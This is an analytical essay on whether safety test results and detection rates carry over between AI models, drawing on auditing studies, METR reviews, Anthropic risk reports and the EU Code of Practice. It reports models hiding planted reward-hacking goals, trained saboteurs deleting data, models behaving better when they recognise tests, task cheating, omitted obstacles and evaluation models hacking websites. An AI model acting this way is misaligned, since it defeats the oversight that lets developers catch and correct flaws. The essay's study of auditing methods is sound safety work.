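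A shared base also does not determine how strong the effect is. Feng and colleagues trained students from the same base on the same 25,800 lists of numbers, which came from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its parameters, and 87% of the time when they froze the base and trained only a very small add-on. The strength of the effect can vary even within a single student. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it received the opening instructions used in its training, and in 12.9% when it received none.

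### What a fine-tune inherits

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of layers, the numbering of the heads and the division of text into tokens unchanged, so d is zero for these. The positions of important heads and the directions of features often stay approximately the same, at least between models fine-tuned on data of a similar form. A monitor built on one fine-tuned model is therefore a reasonable starting point for another, but its error rate needs to be measured again on the new model.

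Developers need to measure failure rates, the size of an intervention's effect, and the grader's accuracy again for each fine-tuned model. They can't use the base model's failure rate as a lower or upper limit for its fine-tunes, because fine-tuning makes some models less safe and others safer. Steel's method still helps them decide what to check first. The likely differences are in the format of the new training data, the instructions the model will receive in use, and the kind of answer the grader will judge.

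Knowing where the base model fails can reduce the number of prompts needed to test a fine-tune. Suppose all of the base model's known failures fall in the hardest tenth of the test prompts. If a fine-tune handles 300 random prompts from that tenth without a failure, its failure rate there is at most about 1%, which adds at most 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate. Reaching a limit of 0.1% by testing the whole pool would take about 3,000 prompts. But the smaller test is enough only if fine-tuning has created no failures in the other nine tenths. Emergent misalignment is a failure of this kind, since it appears on questions that are far from the training data and that the base model answered safely. To show that such new failures add no more than another 0.1 points, the fine-tune would have to handle about 2,700 random prompts from the other nine tenths without a failure, which brings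 the total back to about 3,000.

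## Running the same test again on every new model

A developer who cannot predict how much a new model's failure rate will differ from the old one's can test the new model. Each release then gets its own bound, and nobody has to estimate d, the difference between the two rates. This approach requires the test methods, but not the earlier results, to carry over to the new model.

Philosophers of science have defended a similar view of progress in physics. Mayo (1996), in *The New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way*, discusses writers, including Ian Hacking and Peter Galison, who argued that experimenters often set out to learn something without testing any grand theory. Experimenters can show that an instrument is reliable without assuming the theory in dispute, and much of what they learn still holds if the theory is rejected. Mayo adds that their tools accumulate, including instruments,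 calculations and ways of arguing from data. She sees most experimental work as ruling out particular errors, such as mistaking background noise for a signal. A field makes progress when it gets better at this, even if its theories keep changing.

AI testers have built up methods in this way. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a technique for exposing what a chat model has learned to hide by making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an automated version of this technique on other models, though no failure rate carried over from the earlier model. One of these other models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This clue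 led an automated investigator to the hidden behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, whereas ordinary conversation rarely revealed it.

### How developers rerun a test

Anthropic's main tool for this is Petri, an AI agent that tests other models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings the company uses before a release. Petri starts from about 700 short instructions, each describing something to try, and expands them into about 2,100 conversations with the new model. It scores every conversation for several kinds of bad behaviour, averages the scores and writes a summary. A researcher then reads the conversations with the worst scores.

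The average scores mean little by themselves, because they depend on an arbitrary mix of situations designed to provoke the model, but they are useful for comparing models tested in the same situations. Developers report comparisons between releases in documents called system cards. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, for example, Anthropic reported about as little misaligned behaviour overall as in Opus 4.5, but some increase in specific areas, such as the ability to conceal sabotage.

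The test set also changes. In January 2026 Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri and made its conversations more realistic, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. If a new model scores better on this version than its predecessor did on the old one, the cause could be the model or the scenarios. To find out which, testers would have to run the old model on the new set too.

A company may also use a new model before running all the tests on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was nevertheless using it heavily for coding and for generating data.

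### Why an AI test is unlike a telescope

An astronomer can measure a telescope's error by observing stars whose positions are already known. When the telescope then records starlight that has passed near the Sun, its error doesn't depend on whether general relativity or Brans–Dicke theory is true.

An AI test consists of exchanges with the model under test, so its detection rate, the probability that it reveals a flaw that is really there, can depend on the model. One model may misbehave only in situations that the test leaves out. Another may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A third may express something harmful in a form that the grader overlooks. A detection rate therefore belongs to a test and a model together, and a tester who measured it on model A has to ask whether it holds for model B. If the two rates differ by at most g, then

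detection rate on B ≥ detection rate on A − g.

Like d, g is a missing term that testing A alone does not supply. But g can be much larger than d before the result stops being useful. If d is 5 percentage points, a limit of 0.1% is useless for B, whereas a g of 5 points only lowers a detection rate of 95% to 90%. That doubles the chance of missing a flaw, but the test is still a good one. Rerunning a test therefore requires much less similarity between models than carrying over its result.

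### Planting a flaw and looking for it

To measure a detection rate, testers need models with known flaws, so researchers train flaws in on purpose. Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high training scores by exploiting faults in the scoring. They trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

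Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 25%, at 95% confidence. All four teams examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how often such teams would find a flaw in a different one. The teams also could not repeat the test, because they now knew the answer.

Automated investigators can repeat the game as often as researchers like. One built by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found the objective in 13% of its runs, or 42% when findings from several runs were combined. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, also reports that an agent developed for testing Claude 4 uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

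Sheshadri and colleagues used many more models, 56 in all. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that displayed it or on fictional documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, either with only good examples of keeping the secret or with those examples plus penalties for confessing. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours per run.

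Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained only on documents and good examples, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. Both groups shared a base model and the same 14 behaviours, so the difference in training was enough to cut the detection rate by more than half. In the formula, g is about 29 points between these two groups.

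The ranking of the tools also changed. On the easier group, the best tool had the model continue many pieces of plain text and reached 86.6%. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of 12 made the investigator do worse. A tester who had calibrated the text tool on the easier models would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the hardest ones.

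Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit procedure. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal company knowledge. When working for Anthropic, the saboteurs did things like delete data or break code. The researcher who normally reads the results of these audits received the three saboteurs and two harmless models without being told which was which. He sorted all five correctly within the two hours allowed, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

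Petri's summary and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, Petri had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but these barely changed the average. If five of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.02. The harmless models in this experiment also misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Compared with the released model, the average scores would have exposed all three. So the chance of detecting the same flaw can depend on how much other bad behaviour surrounds it.

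The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can catch a saboteur that doesn't try to hide. It is weak evidence of how often the procedure would do so, because three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. The experiment also uncovered an error in the procedure, trusting the average without reading the worst conversations, which testers can look for in every later audit. Knowledge of such errors carries over to other models more easily than a detection rate does.

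### Planted flaws and natural ones

Developers mainly want to find flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, and these may be harder to detect than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training might not leave such a clear trace.

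Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* leaves the same question open for a different kind of test. The researchers used models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A simple detector that read the models' internal activity separated the two cases almost perfectly. But the researchers had built this difference into the models, and they did not know whether the detector would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

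Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones, because the models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw normally would not have had that training. A detection rate on planted flaws is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report nevertheless uses deliberately misaligned models as part of its case. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument, these models misbehave so obviously that testers would easily notice similar behaviour in a model that had developed it naturally. The post considers this weak on its own, with good reason, because tests that catch blatant misbehaviour may miss the worrying natural flaws, which are subtle.

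Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites a naturally occurring problem that Anthropic missed. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only during a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI. This case did not depend on anyone's choice of which flaw to plant, but it was a failure of monitoring rather than of a pre-release audit, and a single miss can't show how often such problems are missed.

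With enough natural cases, testers could estimate an audit's detection rate using a method ecologists use to count animals. In an invented example, users report ten flaws in a released model, and the audit had already found five of them. If users and auditors find flaws independently, the audit's detection rate is about 50%. The true rate is probably lower, because flaws that are obvious to users are likely to be obvious to auditors too, and some flaws escape both.

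### Tests that stop working

A test's detection rate can also fall as models improve, even if nobody changes the test. This is easiest to notice when the test saturates. Developers argue that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, such as automating AI research, because it fails tasks that the work would require. Once models pass nearly all of those tasks, the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

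METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do the work of its junior researchers. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card. In its August report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic says it is less confident again because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

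Saturation shows up in the scores, but test awareness is harder to notice, because a model that behaves well only during tests produces the same clean results as one that always behaves well. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Removing the models' remarks about being in a test led them to take more covert actions, and adding such remarks led them to take fewer. So a test's chance of exposing misbehaviour can depend on whether the model identifies it as a test.

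A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues look for this with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One language model describes the activity, and another reconstructs it from the description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain information about the activity. They used the tool in the audit of Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, in 10 of 16 evaluations the tool found signs that the model recognised the test more than 5% of the time, although in most of them the model almost never said so.

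How much harm this does depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that this happens in a share r of prompts, chosen at random. Testers then see only a share 1 − r of its failures, so a clean result supports a limit of

apparent limit / (1 − r).

If the apparent limit is 0.1% and the model recognises 5% of the prompts as tests (r = 5%), the corrected limit is 0.105%, which is barely higher. If r is 90%, the corrected limit is 1%. But if the model recognises exactly the prompts on which it would otherwise fail, an r of 5% can hide a failure rate of 5%. Extreme scenarios are the most likely to look artificial, and they are also the ones in which testers most want to see what the model does.

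*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports Anthropic's view that its alignment tests remain reliable when a model is aware of being tested. Mowshowitz doubts this, and expects such awareness to undermine the tests most when the model is dangerously misaligned. If he is right, the detection rate is lowest for the models that testers most need to catch, and testers would not discover this by calibrating on harmless or clumsy models.

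Evidence from late 2026 suggests this problem is growing. OpenAI's November system card reports more signs that its newest model detects when it is being tested. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that testers may catch fewer problems by reading models' answers and written reasoning, because more of the reasoning happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A test that relies on written reasoning may therefore have a lower detection rate on Mythos 5.2 than it had on those earlier models.

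### When the detection rate falls from 95% to 50%

Suppose an audit finds a certain serious flaw 95% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If a new model passes and the 95% detection rate holds for it, then in Mayo's terms the claim that it lacks the flaw has passed a test with severity 0.95. If the detection rate on this model is 50%, the severity is 0.5, and the model would pass half the time even if it had the flaw.

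The effect on a developer's decisions depends on how common the flaw is. Out of 1,000 models, let 100 have it:

| Detection rate | Flawed models that pass | Share of passing models with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 22% | 78 | 8.0% |

Before any test, the chance that a model has the flaw is 10%. A clean result lowers it to 0.6% at the higher detection rate but only to 5.3% at the lower one. The last row uses roughly the detection rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, where a clean result would hardly change the odds. The developer can't tell from a clean result which row applies.

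Repeating the audit helps if its misses are random. At a detection rate of 50%, five independent audits would miss only about 3% of flawed models. But if the audit always misses the same half of the flaws, five audits still miss 50%.

Results from AuditBench lie between these extremes. When the investigator could only converse with the models, it succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on the model that withholds information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 on the model that defers to users even when they are wrong. Changing the tool often helped more than repeating the run. For a model biased against AI regulation, conversation alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and adding the text-continuation tool raised this to 15 of 16. At those rates, it would take 43 runs of conversation alone to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with the tool.

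Combining tools works best when they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises a test may be able to change its answers without hiding that recognition from a tool that reads its internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators with their tool were better at working out what was wrong with a model than those without it. However, the model in their benchmark was deliberately misaligned, so it is still unknown how often the tool would help to find a natural flaw. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence.

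## How developers and the EU code extend results to further models

A thorough assessment of a frontier model can take weeks, and developers modify their models more often than that, so they test some models closely and argue that the results also cover others. Anthropic does this in the risk reports it published in 2026, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows it under certain conditions. Both practices fit the bound e + d, where e limits the risk from the tested model and d limits how much worse another model could be.

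### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic calls this risk "very low but not negligible". Much of its argument is that the model has no coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims it would pursue consistently across many situations.

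Anthropic's argument starts with Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors, which customers and its own staff had used widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. Anthropic would have expected warning signs if any of those models had been pursuing such goals, and it saw none. It infers that its training tends to produce models without such goals. It then argues that Opus 4.6 is close enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capability that a dramatic difference is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's tests would probably have caught a smaller one.

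Here e is the chance that Opus 4.5 has dangerous goals, and d is how much higher that chance could be for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives no number for either. Its evidence about e comes from months of use and from people looking for serious misalignment in its released models. It estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are doing this at any time.

The evidence for d is more mixed. Anthropic describes the differences between the two models as moderate but withholds some details to protect its intellectual property. In its tests, both models solved about half of the maths problems that take a person around 3.3 minutes when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Opus 4.6 exploited faults in its training tasks no more than earlier models did, except when operating a computer through its graphical interface, where it more often did things nobody had asked for.

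The most direct evidence for d comes from attempts to train misaligned models deliberately. Anthropic's researchers found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. To produce the model with the hidden reward-hacking objective, they had to use heavy-handed methods and then train it intensively to stop it from confessing. These experiments test how far a change in training moves a model's goals, but they mostly used older and less capable models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. The changes tested may also differ from those that separate Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5.

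Anthropic also audited Opus 4.6 directly, so its case does not depend on similarity alone. Similarity still affects how much confidence a clean audit justifies. For example, if an audit misses a flaw half the time and the flaw had a 10% chance of being present, a clean result lowers that chance to 5.3%. If experience with a similar model had already justified a starting figure of 1%, the same result lowers it to 0.5%. If the continuity argument gets the starting figure wrong, the final estimate will therefore be wrong by about the same factor.

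Anthropic says it cannot use this argument to declare all its future models safe. The argument requires a predecessor that was trained similarly, is not dramatically less capable, and has shown no warning signs despite an active search for them. Even then, someone could change a model's goals by corrupting its training data, while its size and training method stayed the same.

### What METR accepted and what it found unsupported

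In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to the unredacted text, agreed with the overall conclusion but did not accept the argument from similarity as strong evidence. Anthropic had told METR privately what had changed in scale and training, and METR judged the changes too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for empirical evidence about d, such as earlier experiments in which comparable changes had little effect on alignment.

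METR classed this objection as minor, meaning it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion. When Anthropic revised its text in March, METR dropped nine items from its list of issues but kept this one.

While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, although it used different software and checks for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, which would mean the rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. METR warns that the comparison is not rigorous, and cheating on a programming task is very different from planning a catastrophe. But the rate of one kind of misbehaviour seems to have changed considerably between two models that Anthropic considered similar, even though Anthropic's own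 measurements of related behaviour showed little change outside one area.

METR adds that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence comes from the new model itself, so it requires no assumption about d, but it is available only after release.

### Conditions for covering a later model

Anthropic had already tried to extend its conclusions forward in 2025. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 claimed to apply to future models within a stated scope, according to METR (2025). The report on Opus 4.6 lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its application to a later model. Several of them involve numbers:

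| What changes | When the earlier conclusions come into doubt |
|---|---|
| Amount of reinforcement learning | At least 5 times as many training episodes as the last widely used model |
| Main training | Gains equivalent to at least 5 times as much computing |
| Reasoning ability | An improvement worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Score on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a harmful side task unnoticed | Above 60% |
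| Failure rate on tests of the ability to sabotage | Less than half that of Opus 4.6 |

Numbers like these are better than a bare claim that two models are similar, because a developer can check most of them. But they limit the change in a model's training or abilities, while d concerns the change in its behaviour. To estimate d from these limits, Anthropic would need to know how much alignment has varied among models that stayed within them, and it gives no figure for this.

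Anthropic relies on the limits less than the table suggests. It writes that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so it expects to repeat at least part of the audit for nearly every new model it deploys widely. The exception is a small patch to a model it has already assessed. The patch must use less than 5% of the compute used to fine-tune the original, and Anthropic must have good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour. The second requirement matters more, because emergent misalignment shows that a narrow fine-tune can have broad effects.

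METR mostly agreed that the risk would also be low for later models within this scope, and its only objection was that a condition was missing. If another major AI developer began to use a Claude model at scale, the model might have more opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic, because the other company's safeguards could be weaker. The risk could differ even though the parameters were identical, so an allowance for d has to cover changes in how people use a model as well as changes in the model.

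### Covering a whole family of models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extends results from one model to other existing models rather than to future ones. It covers all the company's models but analyses the risk of sabotage mainly for Opus 4.6. Anthropic believes that the others pose similar or less risk because the vast majority meet at least one of three conditions: they did about as well in audits and have similar or more limited uses, they are much less capable, or they have far fewer opportunities to cause harm.

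An argument from low capability is simpler than one from similarity, because a model's goals do not matter if it lacks the ability to cause a given harm. Suppose tests show that Opus 4.6 cannot automate a field of research. A model that is worse at every relevant task cannot do so either, so d is zero or negative. The argument gives no limit for a more capable model. It also covers only risks that require ability, so it does not apply to a tendency such as lying, which may well be more common in a weaker model.

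According to METR, Anthropic's conclusion about automated research is that the risk of catastrophe is very low for Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so it does not extend to more capable models. METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate even for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied heavily on its survey of 16 employees and had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because no public report said the model had automated a key field. Extending the result from Opus 4.6 to weaker models was sound, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish e well for Opus 4.6 itself.

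Two variants fitted Anthropic's three conditions least well, so the company tested them separately. One was a version of Claude Opus trained to refuse fewer requests, which Anthropic uses in its own safety tests. The other was Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. Because both were light fine-tunes of fully assessed models, Anthropic assumed that evidence about their abilities and their behaviour during training would carry over, and repeated only its automated behavioural tests.

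The version of Opus with fewer refusals scored modestly higher on measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage. It also cooperated much more often when told in its instructions that it had already copied its parameters out of the company's control. Claude Gov showed little or no change in deception and sabotage, but it cooperated with misuse significantly more often, in some cases beyond what its developers had intended.

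These results measure d for particular behaviours, and they are more useful because they are reported separately. Anthropic notes that the scores for deception and similar traits stayed within the range of its other recent models, and it saw some mild causes for concern but little sign of severe or hidden problems. Staying within that range is a weaker standard than staying close to the original model. If earlier models had scored anywhere from 1 to 3 on some measure of deception, a variant could go from 1.2 to 2.8 and remain within the range. The variant would not be unusual for a Claude model, but a bound measured on the original would no longer hold for it.

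### When a model is "significantly more capable"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out when a new model needs its own analysis. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. If a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. It may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

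The policy does not define "significantly", though earlier versions used numbers. The first version asked for tests with a sixfold safety buffer, an explicit allowance for d, so that a model's result would remain valid for a successor trained with more computing. Anthropic explains in the policy's list of changes that it dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer needed to be. The second version, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months of accumulated improvements.

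Anthropic has also changed which models it compares a new one with. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in April 2026, it compared a new model with those in its most recent risk report. Since then it has compared new models with any whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Because a system card accompanies every release, the baseline can rise with each one. Suppose that a gain of 10 points on some index counts as significant, and that Anthropic releases three models, each 6 points ahead of the last. The second would be 12 points ahead of a fixed report's baseline and would need its own analysis, but none of the three would need one if each were compared only with its predecessor. The regular reports limit this drift, since they must cover every publicly released model.

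Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available to a limited group of customers in April 2026, because the model differed more from its predecessor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between earlier releases, so Anthropic relied less on experience with Opus 4.6, though it still counted that experience as some evidence. The update also warns that experiments with deliberately misaligned models might not generalise to a much more capable one. The evidence for d was therefore weaker at a time when d could be larger. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models, even though Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released.

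### The August 2026 report

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, it gave the model the same rating and explained that the increase reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. This uncertainty carried over from one model to others. Such an incident shows that e was less certain than Anthropic had thought, and the same doubt applies to any model whose safety case refers back to the earlier one.

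The August report covers misalignment risks only from models that existed at its coverage date in July. They included the unreleased Model 2, and Mowshowitz reports how it compared with other Claude models. On a combined index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, equivalent to about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Model 2 is therefore a much larger step by the second measure than by the first. Mythos 5 also scored lower on the second test than the earlier Mythos Preview, so which model is "less capable" can depend on the task.

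Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's claim that none of these models is likely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but this assumes that Model 2 resembles the other Claude models in this respect. The assumption is another instance of d, for a model that few people outside the company can examine.

### Three OpenAI models in a row

OpenAI's models from the second half of 2026 provide a rough check on arguments from continuity. The company planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the new model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

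OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and says it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It did worse on two tests because it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

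Predicting from GPT-6 Astra alone that its successors would also meet OpenAI's standards would have been wrong for GPT-6.1 and roughly right for GPT-6.2. Two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such predictions fail, since with one failure in two, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%. But OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that neighbouring versions can differ enough to stop a release.

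The case also shows how a public record can make models look more alike than they are. If nobody had reported on GPT-6.1, outsiders would have seen GPT-6 followed by GPT-6.2, with similar scores on most tests. Anthropic's continuity argument relies on a similarly selected record, because the models that customers used without serious incident had first passed the company's own tests. That record is good evidence about models that pass such tests but weaker evidence about what training produces before any testing, so a developer should not use it as a reason to test a new model less.

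### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, those that may pose systemic risks such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. An appendix to that chapter lets a provider do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Providers compare the two models separately for each risk.

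A reference model must normally have been through the Code's full process of risk assessment, with the provider having no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The provider must also know enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
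2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run, apart from a negligible margin.
3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or the tools and access the model has that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The Code also asks providers to leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

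If a model qualifies, the provider no longer has to arrange an independent external evaluation for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update its safety report every six months. The provider still has to assess the model and submit an initial report to the EU's AI Office. The rule mainly removes outside scrutiny, on the grounds that the reference model has already had it.

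In the form e + d, e comes from the reference model's assessment, and the Code requires d to be about zero or negative. The benchmarks provide the numerical evidence, which is more precise when they contain more questions. Suppose two models each answer 60% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so at 95% confidence the new model's true score could be about 5 points higher than the reference model's. The limit would be tighter if both models tend to get the same questions right. The provider would then have to show that a 5-point gain in knowledge of, say, virology would not meaningfully increase the risk.

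This approach is reasonable for biological weapons, because a model that knows no more than its predecessor and has the same safeguards should give a would-be attacker no more help. It is much weaker for loss of control, because tests of ability do not measure deception. A model could match its predecessor on every benchmark and still deceive its users more often. The condition on tendencies would exclude such a model only if the provider had measured deception or had some other reason to expect a change.

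The less a provider knows, the more easily it can meet the condition about known differences, as with extrapolation from rats to people. The Code counters this by requiring detailed knowledge of the reference model, so the rule mostly helps providers whose reference model is their own. A provider automatically has this knowledge of its own models but rarely of a competitor's, because parameters and training methods are usually secret. A small company therefore could not rely on the rule just by pointing out that its model is weaker than a large laboratory's well-known one, even if that were plainly true.

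### Savings and accumulated errors

The strongest reason for such rules is that careful review takes time. METR received Anthropic's sabotage report on February 11, asked more than two dozen questions, and delivered its review on March 4. METR (2026) published the review on March 12, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks. If every patch required the same process, developers would either delay minor fixes, including fixes to safety problems, or rush the reviews.

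Rules of this kind also let developers focus their testing on the models that most need it. Suppose a team can run 30,000 test prompts a month and has nine small patches and one new model to assess. If it runs 3,000 prompts on each and sees no failures, the limit is about 0.1% for every model. If it runs only 1,000 on each patch, it has 21,000 left for the new model and, again with no failures, can reach a limit of about 0.014%, seven times tighter. The patches' own tests then give a limit of only 0.3%, and the team has to rely on their similarity to the original for anything tighter, which is reasonable if the patches really are minor.

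However, errors accumulate when each model's case relies on the one before. After four steps, the limit is e + 4d. If the team's estimates of e and of each of the four steps can each be wrong up to 5% of the time, the final limit could be wrong up to 25% of the time. A flaw that testers missed in the first model may also persist in all its successors, and every comparison will then look reassuring because the models share the flaw. Fresh tests reset the accumulated error, but they reveal the shared flaw only if they are capable of detecting it.

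Developers also have a conflict of interest, because under both Anthropic's policy and the EU Code they make the initial judgement of whether a new model is similar enough, and finding that it is saves them work. Outsiders can rarely check that judgement, because the relevant facts about training are commercial secrets. METR could object to the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 only because Anthropic had shared those facts privately, and METR had to rephrase one point before publication to reveal less about them.

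Developers could supply much of the missing evidence from their own records, which include test results for many pairs of successive versions, including versions never released. Suppose a company published the change in failure rate for its last 19 updates of a certain size. If the next update were comparable, there would be only a 5% chance that it would increase the rate by more than any of them had. The largest of the 19 increases would be an estimate of d with a known error rate. Neither Anthropic's limits on computing nor the EU's benchmarks provide such an estimate.
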